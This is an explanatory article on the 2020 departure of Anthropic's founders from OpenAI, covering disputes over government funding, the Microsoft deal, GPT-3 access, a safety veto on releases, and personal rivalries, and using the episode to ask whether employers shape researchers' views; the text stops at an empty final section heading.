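# The founding of Anthropic by departing OpenAI staff, and what it shows about how far an employer shapes its researchers' views

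## What happened in December 2020, and why does it bear on employer influence?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company known mainly for its Claude models. Seven former colleagues from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in early 2021. The best known of them, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's vice president of research until December 2020, when he resigned and a group of colleagues left with him. Both companies are now frontier labs, meaning they train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. In November 2026, around the time Anthropic went public, The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) ranked it among the world's most valuable companies.

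The founding also serves as a test case for whether AI companies shape their safety researchers' views. Some outsiders suspect that researchers who arrive with doubts, then spend years among colleagues who believe that responsible people must build powerful AI before irresponsible people do, gradually come to believe it too. Amodei spent four and a half years at OpenAI, helped to run it, and then left to start a competitor. His departure is evidence against this suspicion, though not a clear refutation, because the competitor also set out to train very large models.

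### OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. That year Sam Altman, who became its chief executive, told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of the company's later restructuring, quotes the email.

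Five years later OpenAI had outside investors and a commercial product. In 2019 the nonprofit had set up a "capped-profit" company under its own control, which limited investors' returns to a fixed maximum. Microsoft invested a billion dollars. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) called OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal" because it used Microsoft's Azure supercomputer and licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft. In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which it described as the most powerful language model to date (OpenAI, 2020). Soon afterwards it launched its first commercial product, an API that let other firms' software send text to the model and receive text back.

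The nonprofit's official mission statement hardly reflected these changes. Fortune (2026) found the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in OpenAI's filings from 2016 onwards. The software developer Simon Willison compared the yearly versions and found the phrase still there in 2020, although OpenAI had dropped a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities two years earlier. Someone who joined in 2016 joined a nonprofit with nothing to sell, but by late 2020 they worked for a business with a product and one very large investor. When an employer changes, its employees can come to disagree with it without changing their own views.

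### The people who left

The following account of what each of Anthropic's seven founders did at OpenAI draws on two November 2026 articles that cover them one by one, *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* in Mint and *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. It also draws on AI Business and a Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished in 2026.

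| Founder | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Joined in 2016 from Google. Research director, then vice president of research; set the research direction together with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist |
| Daniela Amodei, his sister | Engineering management and recruiting, then joint head of the language-model project; later vice president of safety and policy |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering and training of GPT-3 |
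| Jack Clark | Joined in 2016 from Bloomberg, where he was a technology reporter. Communications, then policy director |
| Jared Kaplan | Physicist at Johns Hopkins University; research consultant to OpenAI in 2019 |
| Sam McCandlish | Safety researcher; wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with Kaplan and others |
| Christopher Olah | Joined in 2018 from Google Brain. Worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |

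Several people in this group worked on safety, but the group also ran a good part of OpenAI's main research and had a great deal of say over what the company did. Brown led the engineering of its flagship model. Kaplan and McCandlish measured how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power. Making models more capable by increasing those quantities, known as scaling, became the basis of the industry. Dario Amodei and Brown helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of a model's answers are better and developers train the model on those judgements.

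The main dates are below. Most of the early ones come from the Wall Street Journal's interviews with current and former employees of both companies.

- 2015: OpenAI launches. Greg Brockman, one of its co-founders, tries to recruit Amodei for the founding team and fails.
- Mid-2016: Amodei joins.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes its charter.
- 2019: OpenAI creates the capped-profit company, and Microsoft invests. In November Altman writes to the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president of research.
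- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3. The API follows.
- December 2020: OpenAI's staff learn at a meeting that Amodei is leaving. The public learns it on 29 December.
- Early 2021: the founders set up Anthropic, which registers in California on 3 February.
- 28 May 2021: Anthropic (2021) announces its first funding round, of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

That first round was 6.5 times the size of an average Series A, usually a start-up's first large investment, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

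The number of people who left depends on who is counted. OpenAI referred to Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. Mint reports that Amodei and six others left in December 2020, and Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, also lists seven people who left that year. Both figures are counts of founders. The Wall Street Journal reports that the two Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees".

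AI Business got to eleven another way, by listing the people on Anthropic's staff in June 2021 who had at some point worked at OpenAI. Six of the eleven are not founders (Amanda Askell, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph, Benjamin Mann, Kamal Ndousse and Catherine Olsson), and two founders, Kaplan and Olah, are missing. Adding those two makes thirteen, or the Amodeis plus eleven, which fits the Wall Street Journal's figure. The fit may be partly luck, and "about a dozen" is probably as exact as one can be. AI Business wrote only that most of the people on its list had left their previous jobs between December 2020 and January 2021, and Kaplan was a consultant with a university post.

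### How OpenAI announced it

OpenAI's statement of 29 December was friendly. The company thanked Amodei for his "tremendous contributions", and Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". The only hint of a difference was a remark that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". OpenAI also announced the promotion of Mira Murati to a post combining research, product and partnerships, and Altman said that the company's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had never been stronger.

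OpenAI wrote in its statement that Amodei "has always shared our goal of responsible AI". Amodei put it more strongly in his farewell to the staff, which the statement quoted: "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity." Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

This is weak evidence, because Dario Amodei was saying goodbye to colleagues, OpenAI chose which of his words to publish, and neither had anything to gain from airing a quarrel. Later accounts describe a quarrel over safety and commerce, and also over trust, power and credit. Anthropic's own early account was no more revealing. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), Daniela Amodei explained the founding as a "focused research bet" by a small set of people who were "highly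 aligned". The two of them also discussed the jobs they were trying to fill.

Even if both sides meant every word, a shared goal this general settles very little. Almost everyone in the field wants AGI to be safe and to benefit humanity, but they can still disagree about strategy, meaning what a lab should build, when it should release it, whom it should sell to and who should decide. How a lab describes the problem and its own role in solving it, which one might call its framing, sits between the goal and the strategy.

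### Two passages of OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's framing is easiest to find in its 2018 charter, a short public statement of principles. Altman published new principles in 2026, which *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) contrasts with the charter, but the charter was in force while Amodei's group worked there. Two of its passages matter for what follows.

In the merge-and-assist clause of its charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. It is an unusual promise for a company to make, and a loose one. OpenAI left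 the details to case-by-case agreements, and the charter doesn't include a procedure for deciding whether a rival is value-aligned or mention a rival made up of OpenAI's own former staff.

In the other passage, OpenAI explains why it builds powerful systems. It says that to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI seems to think that people who do not build the leading systems will have too little influence over the outcome.

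Together, the passages suggest that a careful organisation has to be at the front, and that OpenAI would rather help another careful organisation than race it. These aims conflict if two labs both accept the cutting-edge passage but neither quite trusts the other's values. Each then has a reason to keep up with the other, and the result is the race that the merge-and-assist clause was supposed to prevent.

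The Wall Street Journal reports that Amodei contributed more to the charter than Brockman did. If Amodei agreed with the charter in 2020, he may have been agreeing partly with views he had put into it himself.

### What the convergence claim is, and three ways it could look true

The convergence claim is that people who join a frontier lab come to share its framing. "Come to share" describes a change, so the claim is false of anyone who already held that view when they arrived. The claim also covers only the lab's framing, so it can be true of someone who rejects the lab's strategy. For example, a researcher could absorb the idea that careful companies must lead, conclude that this particular company is not careful enough, and resign.

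Agreement inside a lab is poor evidence that anybody's views have changed. Suppose eight of a lab's ten researchers accept its framing. Perhaps the lab attracted and hired eight people who already accepted it, which is selection. Perhaps only four already accepted it and the other four changed their minds after joining, which is influence. Or perhaps the lab once had sixteen researchers, evenly divided, and six of the doubters quit, which is attrition. A survey of the ten would give the same result in each case, but only influence would support the convergence claim.

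In his classic 1987 article "The People Make the Place", the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations attract certain kinds of people, choose among them, and lose those who fit badly, so their staff become more alike over time. This can happen without the employer changing anyone.

If selection mostly explains the founders' views, their main beliefs should be older than their jobs at OpenAI and should survive their leaving. Some of the evidence fits. Globes reports that Clark, on leaving Bloomberg for OpenAI in 2016, wrote to a colleague that he had never believed in a cause so strongly. Daniela Amodei had known Kaplan and Olah for years before any of them founded a company, Brown and McCandlish had shared a flat, and Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the seven had long worked on AI safety arguments together, partly at Google Brain and in physics. But the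 Wall Street Journal reports that Dario Amodei joined OpenAI because its roster of talent impressed him, which is a reason to like his future colleagues but little evidence of whether he shared their framing. He also gave his account of the group's history after the split, as head of the company it had founded.

If OpenAI influenced the founders, by contrast, their views should have moved towards OpenAI's during their employment, and moved furthest in those who stayed longest. Their time there varied more than "up to five years at OpenAI" suggests: Amodei and Clark had been there since 2016, Olah since 2018, and Kaplan had consulted in 2019. The crudest version of the claim is that time in a lab produces agreement about everything. If that were true, Amodei and Clark should have been the least likely to leave, but both did. Their departure is still consistent with a narrower claim, that employment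 shapes how researchers frame a problem, because the founders could have rejected OpenAI's strategy and kept its understanding of the problem.

Even then, it would be unclear who had influenced whom. According to Globes, the Amodeis had managed the other founders' work at OpenAI. For most researchers, "the employer" is in practice a manager and a few close colleagues, and in this case the managers left too. Brown or McCandlish might have absorbed a great deal at OpenAI, but from the Amodeis rather than from Altman. The founders also didn't have to agree on everything to leave together. Globes reports that Olah long favoured a nonprofit devoted to safety research over a commercial company.

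The people who left probably disagreed with OpenAI more than the people who stayed. If so, attrition raised average agreement at OpenAI in the winter of 2020–21 without changing anyone's mind. Anyone who surveyed the staff a year later would have found them more united and might have credited OpenAI with persuading them. Anthropic started out with the same kind of unity. In June 2021 AI Business could find only one publicly listed employee, Andrew Jones, who had not previously worked at OpenAI.

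## What did the two sides disagree about?

OpenAI's friendly announcement in December 2020 hinted at one difference, which was that the departing group would do less product development and more research. Journalists have since reported much of the rest. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026, and *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of its passages about Amodei. Kevin Roose published an essay in The Atlantic that September. The Chinese journalist 龙 reports in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* that Roose interviewed more than 150 people. The Wall Street Journal investigation that To Vima republished covers some of the same events.

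Much of this material comes from one side. Farrow and Marantz had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew, and they quote Clark, who now works for Anthropic. Notes made at the time are usually better evidence than memories, but 龙 reports that Amodei had begun to write down the times he thought Altman had misled him. Someone keeping such a record is unlikely to note the other side's best arguments as carefully.

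### Raising money from governments

In 2017 OpenAI needed money, because Elon Musk, its main financial supporter, was pulling out. That autumn Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, Page Hedley, who gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on avoiding an arms race over AI. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies with one another, and later with the American government, as a step towards international coordination. According to the Wall Street Journal, this gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments.

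Accounts differ on what Brockman proposed. The Journal reports that when Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the New Yorker's version, in which OpenAI would play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, a Taiwanese report on Roose's essay, the first idea was an international consortium to share the benefits of AGI and manage its risks, and this later turned into an auction of rights to OpenAI's future technology. Inside OpenAI it became known as the "countries plan".

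According to 龙, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from any private company. If OpenAI was going to lose the technology anyway, it might as well sell it while it needed the money. Selling to all the nuclear powers at once would also keep any one of them from having a monopoly.

In a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, Amodei objected that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He also asked how OpenAI could show that it served all of humanity once it was selling access to future AGI, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese report on Roose's essay. The Wall Street Journal adds that he thought selling AGI to Russia and China was tantamount to treason, and that he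 considered quitting.

Clark's description of the plan, which thezvi quotes from the New Yorker, helps explain the arms-race objection. Clark said that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. If neither of two rival governments pays OpenAI, both keep their money and neither falls behind. But if one pays, it gains an advantage, and the other has to pay as well or go without AGI. So both pay, and neither ends up ahead. OpenAI would raise more money the more the governments feared one another. Brockman's remark about the world order is about the situation after every power had bought in, whereas Amodei was worried about what the bidding would do before then.

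OpenAI disputes this account. According to PC Gamer, it called the New Yorker's characterisation "ridiculous" and described the discussions as ideas "batted around at a high level" about encouraging cooperation between nations. Its spokesperson told The Atlantic that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman has said he wasn't serious.

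The documents and witnesses make that last claim hard to accept in full. Farrow and Marantz report that executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, and a junior researcher remembers hearing the plan at a company meeting and thinking it insane. Discussing a plan with a donor and at a company meeting goes somewhat beyond brainstorming. But the two sides' accounts overlap more than they first seem to. Roose's version also begins with an international project, and "selling AGI" is a loose name for auctioning rights to something nobody had built. OpenAI's executives probably discussed such a sale in some form, but they never carried it out.

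Accounts differ on why OpenAI dropped the plan. In the New Yorker passage that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. In Roose's account, Microsoft's investment made the plan unnecessary, and that investment came only in 2019. If Farrow and Marantz are right, employees changed their employer's strategy by threatening to leave, three years before Amodei's group did leave. Hedley told them that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Hedley, whom Amodei had hired, was guessing at Altman's motives, but his remark suggests that people on Amodei's side already doubted whether an argument about safety could win on its merits.

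### The Microsoft merger veto

When OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival that came close to AGI first. Altman agreed, according to the New Yorker. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in a passage that thezvi quotes.

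To see why a single provision could do so much damage, suppose that another careful lab looks likely to build AGI within two years.

1. Under the charter, OpenAI should now stop competing and start helping. What it has to offer is its researchers, its models, its computing power and its money.
2. The most complete way to put all of this at the other lab's disposal is to merge with it or let it buy OpenAI. 龙 describes an acquisition as the likeliest way of carrying out the clause.
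3. Because of the new provision, OpenAI needs Microsoft's permission to do that.
4. Microsoft has strong reasons to refuse. It invested in OpenAI for a share of the profits and for access to the technology. After a merger, both might pass to a company in which Microsoft owns nothing, or even to a direct competitor: DeepMind, for instance, belongs to Google.
5. OpenAI can't overrule Microsoft by pointing to the charter. The charter is only a statement of principles, while Microsoft has a contract.

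OpenAI's promise would then amount to "we will join a safer rival if Microsoft lets us", and Microsoft would have the most to lose in the situation OpenAI wrote the clause for. Some of the harm would also come early, because a careful competitor has less reason to hurry if it trusts OpenAI to step aside, and that trust is harder to maintain once an outside investor can forbid the merger.

Even with the veto, OpenAI could carry out part of the clause without merging with anyone. It could stop training its own models, publish what it knew, or lend the other lab some of its researchers. A company whose investors expect a return might well do none of this, but the merger provision alone wouldn't prevent it. Amodei's "eighty per cent" is therefore best read as a measure of how much the clause mattered to him.

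The accounts conflict on what Altman told Amodei. In the New Yorker's version, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. In Roose's version, as 龙 reports it, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had rejected the protection he wanted, and Amodei came to believe that Altman had either given way to close the deal or never raised the matter. In both versions, Amodei asked for protection against a Microsoft veto and didn't get it, so it hardly matters to the dispute over strategy which one is right.

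Altman's reply is about the conversation and doesn't defend the provision, though a defence isn't hard to construct. Investors often want a say over mergers, since a merger can destroy what they paid for. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stay at the cutting edge, which had become expensive. If it had turned Microsoft down to protect its promise to help a safer rival, it might have had little left to offer one. Amodei seems to have accepted part of this reasoning. Although he disliked the turn to commerce, he gave Altman a list of conditions for the deal.

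Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board, had a different objection to the capped-profit company: he argued when it was created that the nonprofit was getting far too little for what it gave up. According to notes from the time that Farrow and Marantz cite, he voted against the change. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it supplied minutes that record an abstention. Karnofsky was not one of the employees who left in 2020, and he was hardly neutral, since he is Daniela Amodei's husband and Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. But his objection shows that someone with a duty to the nonprofit also thought it was giving up too much for outside money.

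### Who got GPT-3 first

The next argument was about which customers could use GPT-3. OpenAI ran a private test before opening the model to outside firms through its API. Amodei feared misuse and asked Altman which customers were taking part, and Altman sent him a list of approved names. Amodei later said he had discovered a second, longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. He suspected that management had bypassed the normal review to speed up the commercial launch, according to 量子位.

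Neither 量子位 nor 龙 gives a reply from Altman on this point, and neither reports that anyone on the longer list did any harm with GPT-3. Perhaps someone just kept adding customers after drawing up the first list, and Altman sent an old copy. Amodei objected that customers could get access without the safety team knowing who had approved them.

In a stranger case, Altman met the rapper Kanye West in 2020 and proposed letting him try GPT-3 before its release. West had recently posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award. Clark, the policy director, thought West too erratic to have early access to a powerful model, and he got his way. Amodei's side tells this as a story about Altman's judgement, but it's also evidence that OpenAI's policy staff could overrule the chief executive, at least in a case this obvious.

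Amodei still seems to have wanted OpenAI to build powerful models. His own group had just built GPT-3, and in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes his view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". On this view, a lab needs powerful models early, presumably to study them, but the public can wait until the lab understands them better. The position is coherent, but a lab spends money on development and earns it from adoption, so one that speeds up development and slows adoption needs very patient backers.

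There is also a case for wider access. Outside users find faults and uses that a lab's own staff would miss, and their payments fund research. An API also lets the lab cut off a customer who misuses the model, which would be impossible if the lab had published the model for anyone to copy.

Brockman thinks the difference goes back to early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, when he, Amodei and Karnofsky debated the right way to build AI in the San Francisco house that Amodei and Karnofsky shared. Brockman argued that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the most bullish predictions, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that they didn't want the public to know, and years later he saw the conversation as an example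 of a core difference between the two companies' philosophies, the Wall Street Journal reports.

This is the closest thing in these accounts to a positive statement of OpenAI's side. Brockman sees himself as having trusted the public, and Amodei as having wanted a few experts and officials to decide how much the public could handle. Like Amodei, he tells a story that makes him look good. His story also fits poorly with the countries plan, in which the buyers would have been governments.

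### A veto over product releases

In 2019 Amodei wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. The following year he asked, as one of his conditions for staying, that the safety team have the power to stop the release of new products, but OpenAI did not accept. 量子位 adds that he would have led this team himself.

The demand was for more than influence. A safety team that only advises reports its concerns and leaves the decision to the chief executive, while one with a veto can keep a product unreleased until it agrees. The two arrangements usually produce the same result. They differ only when the safety team considers a product too dangerous and the chief executive wants to release it anyway, which was the case that worried Amodei. He believed that OpenAI's managers would set aside any safeguard that conflicted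 with commercial interests. Even a well-meaning chief executive might do so fairly often, because a delay loses the company customers it can count, while the harm avoided is uncertain and may be invisible.

Managers thought Amodei was using safety to get more power over decisions, 量子位 reports. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei often declared something the morally right thing to do, and that appealing to safety was a shortcut to winning any argument. People outside the safety team found this infuriating, according to 龙. A colleague who disagreed about a customer or a launch date could seem not to care whether AI was safe.

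The managers' objection has some force even apart from Amodei's manner. Somebody has to judge what counts as too dangerous, and a person with a veto can stop the company's income without being responsible for paying its staff. They could also hold up one product until they got their way on another. But a safety team offers little protection against a chief executive's mistakes if the chief executive can always overrule it. Which risk seems worse depends a good deal on how dangerous one expects the products to be. In 2020 OpenAI was selling access to a text generator, and Amodei was presumably thinking about its successors.

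龙 reports that Amodei thought Altman would probably refuse his demand for a veto, but hoped it would push Altman towards a compromise. If so, the demand is good evidence of what Amodei thought was wrong with OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what he would have settled for. He also had other conditions about whom he reported to and worked with.

### "Market" and "public-good" companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types, market and public-good. Market companies, in which he included OpenAI, think they will make the world better by building and selling products that benefit people, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. According to the Wall Street Journal, he wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

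It's hard to say what these are percentages of. They could refer to staff, computing power, money or management attention, and some work is both public-good work and market work. For example, a lab might train a large model, study it for dangerous behaviour and then sell access to it, so the training would serve both purposes. The numbers make more sense as a ranking of priorities, in which a lab should have a business but shouldn't let it set the lab's direction.

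The Journal's summary also doesn't explain why a quarter of the ideal company should be in the market at all. The most likely reason is cost. 龙 reports that Amodei, in his 2021 founding vision for Anthropic, estimated that building AGI would take about ten billion dollars. That is roughly eighty times what Anthropic raised in its first round, and few donors could cover it. A company with customers could at least try to, though its need for money would push it towards a larger market share than 25%.

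Amodei criticized OpenAI more gently in the memo than in his notes. By his definition, people at a market company sincerely believe that their products do good, so he was accusing OpenAI of having the wrong mix, not of greed. OpenAI could have rejected the label anyway. A nonprofit still controlled it, it had researchers working on safety, and many of its staff would have said that a useful product is a public good. Amodei wrote the memo while a group was forming around him to start a new company, so it partly described the company he wanted to run.

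### Goals, means and who decides

People often say that the two sides shared a goal but disagreed about means and control. Amodei's farewell message and most of the individual disputes support this reading.

| Dispute | Disagreement about means | Disagreement about who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Money from governments (2017) | Whether to finance the lab by selling states a claim on AGI | Which governments would end up controlling the technology |
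| Microsoft's investment (2019) | What to concede in return for a billion dollars | Whether an investor may block a merger |
| Access to GPT-3 (2020) | How widely and how soon to let customers in | Who approves them |
| Release veto (2020) | How safe a product must be before launch | The safety team or the chief executive |
| Parting memo (2020) | How to divide a lab's effort between products and public goods | Hardly at issue |

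Nobody in these disputes proposed that OpenAI should stop trying to build AGI. When Amodei grew pessimistic about OpenAI in 2019, he considered moving to DeepMind, which also aimed to build it. Hao writes that the two camps that later formed around AI, the "Doomers" who feared it and the "Boomers" who wanted it faster, were "preaching from the same bible." In her account, both treated AGI as increasingly certain and claimed the moral authority to keep control of its development. She is describing whole movements, which some people took Anthropic and OpenAI to represent, so this is only indirect evidence about Amodei and Altman.

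Amodei shared at least part of this view of AGI before he worked at OpenAI. In the 2016 debate, all three men already thought that AI might change everyone's life, and they were arguing about how to build it.

The usual summary also omits a factual disagreement about risk. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao reports that Anthropic's founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and other OpenAI executives over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. People with the same goals can disagree about this. Suppose two executives agree that releasing a product would bring 1 unit of benefit and that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. One thinks the release raises the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. He expects 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 units of harm, so he releases the product. The other thinks the added chance is one in a thousand. She expects 10 units of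 harm, ten times the benefit, so she refuses. They share a goal, but he will find her obstructive and she will find him reckless. Hao says that Amodei saw Altman's conduct in a similar way, as immoral behaviour that could put humanity's future at risk.

The evidence that the goals themselves differed is weaker, though Amodei sometimes argued as if they did. In 2017 he questioned whether OpenAI could claim to serve humanity while selling access to AGI, and according to 龙 he saw the later turn to commerce as a departure from OpenAI's promise to work free of the need for financial returns. He seems to have feared that money was changing from a means into an end, which can happen in an organisation without anyone deciding on it. Altman could answer that OpenAI never carried out the countries plan, that West never got GPT-3, and that the Microsoft deal paid for the kind of research Amodei wanted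 to do. The claim that Altman's ultimate aims were different is based mostly on what his opponents inferred from his choices.

Amodei's demands became steadily harder to override. In 2017 he argued against a plan, in 2019 he asked for protection in a contract, and in 2020 he asked for the power to stop a release. He would say he needed more power because arguments and promises had failed, while his critics at OpenAI would say he had wanted that power all along. Either explanation would account for his asking for a veto, so the request doesn't show which is right. It would help to know whether he would have accepted a veto held by someone else, such as an independent panel, but no account of the negotiations mentions either side offering one.

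## How much of the break was about trust, power and credit?

OpenAI's executives also fought over things with no obvious connection to safety, such as who could join a project and who got to meet Barack Obama. Most of the evidence comes from an investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that Hagey found plenty of support for the story that the founders left over safety, but also personal slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and Brockman.

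### Two promises about who was in charge

The bad feeling began with layoffs. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee's contributions. OpenAI then dismissed between six and twelve of its 60 employees, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei watched colleagues lose their jobs one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

After Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei met and agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two wouldn't be in charge, and Altman promised. Later, in a meeting about reporting lines, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

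Farrow and Marantz, in a New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes, call this a secret deal in which Altman would become chief executive and, in exchange, would resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman disputes that description and says he took the job only because people asked him to. Brockman confirms an arrangement but calls it informal. He says Altman offered, unprompted, to step down if both men ever asked, and when they objected, insisted for "purely altruistic" reasons.

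Strictly speaking, Altman could have kept both promises, because being able to remove a chief executive is not the same as running the company. But Amodei didn't want to work under these two men and had agreed to stay on the understanding that he wouldn't. Altman had a strong reason to listen to them, since he could lose his job at their request. Even if Brockman is right about Altman's motives, Amodei made his decision without knowing about the offer.

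Altman may not have planned to deceive anyone. In a blog post of April 2026 he admitted to being "conflict-averse, which has caused great pain for me and OpenAI", according to The Decoder. People who hate conflict often tell each side what it wants to hear. Even if that explains Altman's behaviour, Amodei would have had just as much trouble relying on what Altman told him.

### Keeping Brockman off the language project

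Brockman had been a friend of the Amodeis. He knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe, spent time at the house she shared with her brother Dario, and later recruited her to OpenAI. In 2016 he and Dario stayed up late training AI agents to play video games.

Brockman and Amodei fell out over the GPT models, which built on work by the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford. Brockman wanted to work on them, but Amodei, then research director, didn't want him involved at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei to let him join. Daniela, who led the project jointly with Radford, told Brockman he couldn't. When Altman looked for a compromise, she said she would give up the leadership rather than accept Brockman, and Altman asked her to stay.

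At a staff meeting, Dario then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified because he felt senior executives were using his preferences to fight each other. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

Hagey and Jin don't include a reply from Brockman. They don't mention a safety argument from Amodei either, and it's hard to think of one. Wanting to choose his own collaborators is a decent reason for a lead researcher to exclude someone, but it concerns management rather than safety. The episode is the clearest case of a fight over control, and the Amodeis won it even though the chief executive sided with Brockman, a co-founder.

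### Credit and promotion

Amodei and his team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he complained to people that Altman underplayed his role. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast, though Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei learned that Brockman and Altman were about to meet former president Obama, he got angry that they had left him out.

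The following year Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November 2019 he told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

This email is better evidence than anyone's later recollections, since Altman wrote it at the time for directors who could have asked Amodei about it. Executives seldom need to negotiate equal publicity unless someone already resents not getting it. The line about denigrating projects suggests that Altman thought Amodei was hard on colleagues whose work he didn't respect.

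People can want credit for reasons other than vanity. A well-known researcher finds it easier to recruit people and get a hearing from officials, so fame is a kind of power inside a lab. Hao points to another reason in *Gods and Demons*. Research on scaling, code generation and RLHF began as safety projects and then made OpenAI a commercial success, and many people who feared AI came to feel that OpenAI had co-opted their work for the opposite purpose. Someone who felt that way could care about credit partly because they cared what the work was for. That explanation fits GPT-3 better than the meeting with Obama.

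### The plotting accusation and the peer reviews

Hagey and Jin report that a few months after the email, Altman summoned the Amodeis to a conference room and accused them of plotting against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another top executive. Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

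Farrow and Marantz tell nearly the same story, based on Amodei's notes and a person who heard about the meeting, but they use the word "coup" instead of plotting. Altman told them, as quoted by thezvi, that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

Even the harsher accusation, in Hagey and Jin's version, is only that the Amodeis got staff to tell the board what they thought of the chief executive. A board needs that information, and Altman's anger about it is a bad sign. But he had some reason for unease, because Karnofsky sat on the board and was married to Daniela, so a complaint from the Amodeis' side could easily reach it. Neither account establishes whether the Amodeis had encouraged the feedback.

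By March 2020 the executives were on such bad terms that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one about Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes and get her way. He showed it first to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

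This quarrel could have been about strategy or power, depending on which processes Brockman had in mind, and Hagey and Jin don't specify them. If Daniela had required staff to complete a check before launching something, she might have considered it a safeguard while Brockman considered it an obstacle, and the review would belong with the disputes about strategy. If she had used procedure to keep people off her projects, Brockman had a fair complaint about power. Either way, Altman was badly placed to referee because he had approved the review in advance.

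### Amodei's conditions for staying

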